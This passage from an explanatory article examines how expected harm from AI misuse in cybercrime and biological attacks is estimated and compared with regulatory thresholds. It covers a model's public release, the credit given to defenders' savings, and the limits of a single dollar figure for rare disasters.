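The columns differ only in the size of the baseline, so they do not test whether AI would really raise phishing attempts by 20%.

The paper compares the results with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53, and concludes that the expected harm from public access to Mythos Preview exceeds it under all three baselines. At the middle baseline, this would hold even if the assumed increases in attempts were 60 times too high. But the comparison is not very informative, because $1 billion is only 0.2% of the yearly damage from cybercrime, and almost any tool that many criminals found useful would exceed it. The law's figure also refers to a single incident, as the paper acknowledges. GovAI instead mentions $100 billion a year, a 20% increase in cybercrime, as a level at which some companies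 would consider further safeguards. The harm from public access would be below that level at the middle baseline and above it at the highest.

The estimate would also be hard to check afterwards, as GovAI considers the data too incomplete to show directly how much AI has added to cybercrime. The $67.9 billion is measured against a world without AI, so withholding one model would prevent less harm than that if criminals could use others.

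### Why there is no biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, counting casualties instead of dollars, but do not derive a threshold. An assessor can use breach reports or tests to correct a wrong estimate for cyberattacks. Estimates for sophisticated biological attacks are harder to correct because there have been almost no modern attempts, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualty figures are hypothetical.

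They also found no suitable test. A threshold would need one that covers the whole process, that current models have not already mastered, and that other organisations have validated. Anthropic's trials with people come closest, but other organisations cannot repeat them independently.

For a future threshold, experts might estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, AI at least doubled the chance of complete success in at least a tenth of the simulation runs. The gains would also have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back, such as obtaining materials, rather than from planning.

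Without this last condition, a model that only improved planning could cross the threshold by doubling a tiny chance of success.

How much a stage holds attackers back also depends on how many routes they have. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, an attacker who can try them all has a 27% chance of completing it. An assessor who modelled only one route would greatly overestimate the barrier. Anterola and colleagues leave open how far this applies to biology.

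### When to subtract defenders' savings

AI also lowers the cost of finding and fixing flaws, but both sets of cyber estimates leave this out. The SaferAI researchers explain the omission by saying that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. Anterola and colleagues call their total an upper bound because it excludes this benefit to defenders. GovAI thinks AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial.

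An assessor should subtract a defensive benefit if the decision under review causes it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, defenders using AI can lower attackers' success rate by a quarter.

| Defenders' access to AI | Harm without the release | Harm with the release | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders make no use of AI | $50 million | $56 million | +$6 million |
| Defenders get it only through the release | $50 million | $42 million | −$8 million |
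| Defenders have it either way | $37.5 million | $42 million | +$4.5 million |

In the last row, defenders could already use another model, or the developer could give them this one without releasing it to the public. The public release therefore does not add to the protection they get from AI, and crediting the release with that protection would hide an increase in harm.

Finding a flaw protects people only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites British agencies that reported in 2023 that criminals could usually get a working attack within a week of a fix's release, while a tenth of devices might still lack the fix four months later. If AI helped criminals get working attacks sooner but did less to speed up how quickly people install fixes, harm could rise even though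 defenders were finding more flaws.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that if defence prevented half of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain, mostly from attacks on large companies. They think AI helps defenders most against low-skill attacks, but offer this as their own judgment.

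Defenders may also save money without preventing any attacks, for example by employing fewer analysts. This is a benefit, but it reduces expected harm only if the assessor counts spending on defence as harm. GovAI's $500 billion figure includes such spending, so cheaper defence would lower it even if criminals stole as much as before.

### What a single dollar figure hides

A fraud that costs $100 million every year has the same expected harm as an attack with a one in 10,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. Insurers and governments can plan for the fraud, whereas the attack would probably never happen but might kill many people if it did.

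When common crimes account for most of the total expected harm, even a large error in the estimate for a rare, severe attack can have little effect on the total. The worst of the ten types of attack in the estimates by Anterola and colleagues is the compromise of a country's most important systems, which does $10 billion of harm per success. They assume that AI adds only about one successful attack of this type every 4,000 years, so the added harm appears in their table as $0.00 billion. If the extra attempts succeeded 100 times as often, they would add $240 million a year, which is still less than half a percent of the total.

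Expected harm is also very uncertain when it depends on an event that nobody has seen. Suppose an engineered pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage and none has occurred in 50 years. That record is compatible with a yearly chance anywhere from zero to about 6%, so the expected harm could be between zero and $600 billion a year. The top of that range is more than GovAI's estimate for all cybercrime. A single number from the range would mostly reflect the assessor's guess about the probability.

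The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that they asked experts for average damage, which is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. For the two dangers above, an assessor could report the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year, which is close to zero for the fraud and 0.01% for the attack. The assessor could also report deaths separately, because converting them to dollars requires a value for a human life, and people who agree about the danger may disagree about that value.
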